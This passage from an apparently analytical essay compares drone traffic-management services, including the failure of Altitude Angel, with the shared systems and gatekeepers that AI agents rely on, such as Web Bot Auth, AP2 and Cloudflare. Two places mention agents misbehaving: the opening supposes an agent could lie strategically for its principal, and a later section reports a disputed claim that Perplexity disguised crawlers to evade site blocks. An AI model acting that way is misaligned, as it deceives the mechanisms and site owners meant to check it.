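But agents could make better systems practical. Seuken and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask drone operators how much they value every possible route, but an agent could answer thousands of such questions for its principal. The rules would still have to make honest answers the best strategy, since an agent could also work out when lying would help its principal.

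### The collapse of Altitude Angel

Altitude Angel, founded in 2014, sold software that let airports and other airspace managers handle requests from drone operators. It also provided Drone Assist, a free app that mapped airspace restrictions, which it had launched in 2016 with NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. NATS (2024) later announced plans to use the company's approval service at some airports.

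Altitude Angel had support from investors and government. Aerospace Testing International reports that the telecoms company BT invested £5 million in early 2023, and that Altitude Angel led an £8.5 million government-funded project to create a 165-mile drone corridor. The project ended in January 2025 with no successor. The company, which had about 50 employees, entered administration on October 7, 2025 (The Gazette, *Appointment of Administrators*, 2025). Administration is an insolvency process in which outside managers try to rescue or sell a business.

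Some services kept running after others had stopped. Coverdrone (2025), an insurer whose app used Altitude Angel's technology, told customers that the free maps still worked but paid flight authorisation did not. Altitude Angel had paused email support, and its staff were doing fewer manual checks of official airspace notices.

Wrong answers were potentially more dangerous than no answers. In *Altitude Angel Administration* (2025), the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warned that pilots who used the service to request permission to fly in restricted zones might receive incorrect notifications, and told them to contact the airport directly.

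Pilots had also begun to use Drone Assist to tell one another where they planned to fly. *Short Notice Temporary Danger Areas*, from the confidential safety-reporting body CHIRP, describes a survey team in Berwick that had posted its plans there several days ahead. The Coastguard closed the area for an emergency without knowing about the team or the app. Voluntary sharing had gaps even before the company failed. After the failure, CHIRP advised pilots not to use the app because it might be inaccurate.

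In January 2026, the Spanish company Indra Group announced a deal to buy the traffic-management platform, including Drone Assist. The platform served 64 airports and had more than 350,000 direct users. Indra planned to let airports, air navigation providers and landowners charge for access according to the time and number of flights. The sale did not immediately restore confidence. The CAA warned in *Drone Assist Update* (2026) that the app might show inconsistent live data, and Dent wrote in *Automated flight programmes need extra planning* that its future remained unclear.

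Butterworth-Hayes, in *Altitude Angel*, blames heavy regulation in the UK and EU, which makes it hard for small firms to earn money from these services. Commercial UAV News blames mounting losses as well as stalled regulation. These explanations fit together, because companies that can't get approval for routine flights have little reason to pay for traffic management. But both outlets serve the drone industry, which wants faster approvals. It is also unclear whether lighter rules would have produced enough customers in time.

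A safety service has to spend money before it earns most of its revenue. Someone has to check airspace notices whether ten drones fly that day or ten thousand, and hundreds of thousands of people using a free app do not pay for that work. UK pilots could check official notices and phone the airport instead. Delivery companies that depend on a supplier to keep their drones apart would have to stop flying or find another supplier if that service stopped.

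In Dallas, much of the money for UTM comes from companies that already fly drones. Commercial UAV News' *A closer look at the Dallas-Fort Worth UTM Key Site* reports that Wing, Zipline and DroneUp built their own UTM services, while Manna uses ANRA's. A delivery company can treat UTM as a cost of flying, but an independent supplier needs enough customers to stay in business.

Aloft, the dominant LAANC supplier, has also changed owners. Versaterm, which sells technology to public safety agencies, bought it in February 2026, according to Willkie (2026), the law firm that advised Versaterm. Many private pilots now rely on a service owned by a company with a different main business.

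### Who runs the systems that agents share

Standards bodies and foundations host many of the protocols agents use. The IETF is developing Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signing agents' web requests, and the FIDO Alliance has taken over Google's payment protocol, AP2. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the InterUSS drone software, also hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other.

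This makes it harder for one company to change a protocol to suit itself, although large companies still write much of the protocols' text. It does not settle who runs the services built on the protocols. ASTM wrote the DSS standard, but somebody still had to host the DSS and issue the tokens. For agents on the web, whoever checks signatures and blocks requests has the equivalent power.

Cloudflare has several of these roles. Its employees help write Web Bot Auth, and sites can let Cloudflare check agents and block them. In 2025, it began testing a way for sites to charge AI crawlers. Because Cloudflare carries so much of the web's traffic, an agent operator that it misjudges could lose access to many sites at once.

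A dispute in August 2025 showed how this might happen. Cloudflare accused Perplexity, the AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around sites' blocks, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

Cloudflare's defenders can point out that somebody has to filter out unwanted bots, and that site owners choose to use Cloudflare and can change its settings or switch to a competitor. Any site can also check a Web Bot Auth signature without Cloudflare's help.

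These are good replies to the charge that Cloudflare controls agents' identities, but they are weaker on the concern that it controls agents' access to sites. Many small site owners will probably keep the default settings, so Cloudflare's defaults could determine which agents can use their sites. Meta and OpenAI are large enough to negotiate if Cloudflare blocks them, but a new agent company may not be. The FAA's plan for the token server offered more protection because it provided for outside audits and agreed procedures for removing a supplier.

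### Industry-run or public?

The best argument for letting industry run shared systems is speed. Reinaldo Negron of Wing told Butterworth-Hayes that companies took less than a year to answer the FAA's request for a way to reduce drone collisions. They also know their own software and can revise the rules without waiting for new regulation. Drones in the United States share airspace every day, while Europe's more prescriptive approach has produced little traffic.

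Public bodies are better placed than companies to decide whose needs come first. A delivery company should not have to decide whether an ambulance drone takes priority over its own drones, and its competitors would have little reason to trust its decision. A public service can also keep running through years when it has too few users to pay for it.

Canada is combining central and private services. NAV CANADA, the non-profit company that runs the country's air traffic control, will provide the central services and connect them to private suppliers, which will deal with drone operators. The first services are due in 2029, about five years after the first shared flights in Dallas. Indra will supply the system, so Canada will still depend on a commercial contractor.

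A similar division could work for agents, with companies running the software and an independent body hearing complaints from operators that lose access. Having government run the entire system would be harder to justify, because no agency has authority over every website and a state service that checked every agent's visits could build a detailed record of what people do online.

### What operators gain by joining

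Drone operators in Dallas had a strong reason to join, because joining helps them get legal permission for flights that earn money. In 2023, the FAA added collisions between drones to the risks covered by its safety policy, Unmanned Airspace reports. Operators that use an accepted UTM service receive what the FAA calls "safety credit" when they apply for waivers or exemptions.

The closest equivalent for agent operators is in payments. Under AP2, an agent without a valid mandate cannot get the payment token it needs to complete a purchase.

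Nikolaev's results suggest that a company running several coding agents on shared code would benefit from coordinating them even if nobody required it.

Operators have much less to gain from identifying agents that only browse public pages. Doing so may get them faster access, but only on sites that recognise signatures, and legal pressure has been weak since the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case.
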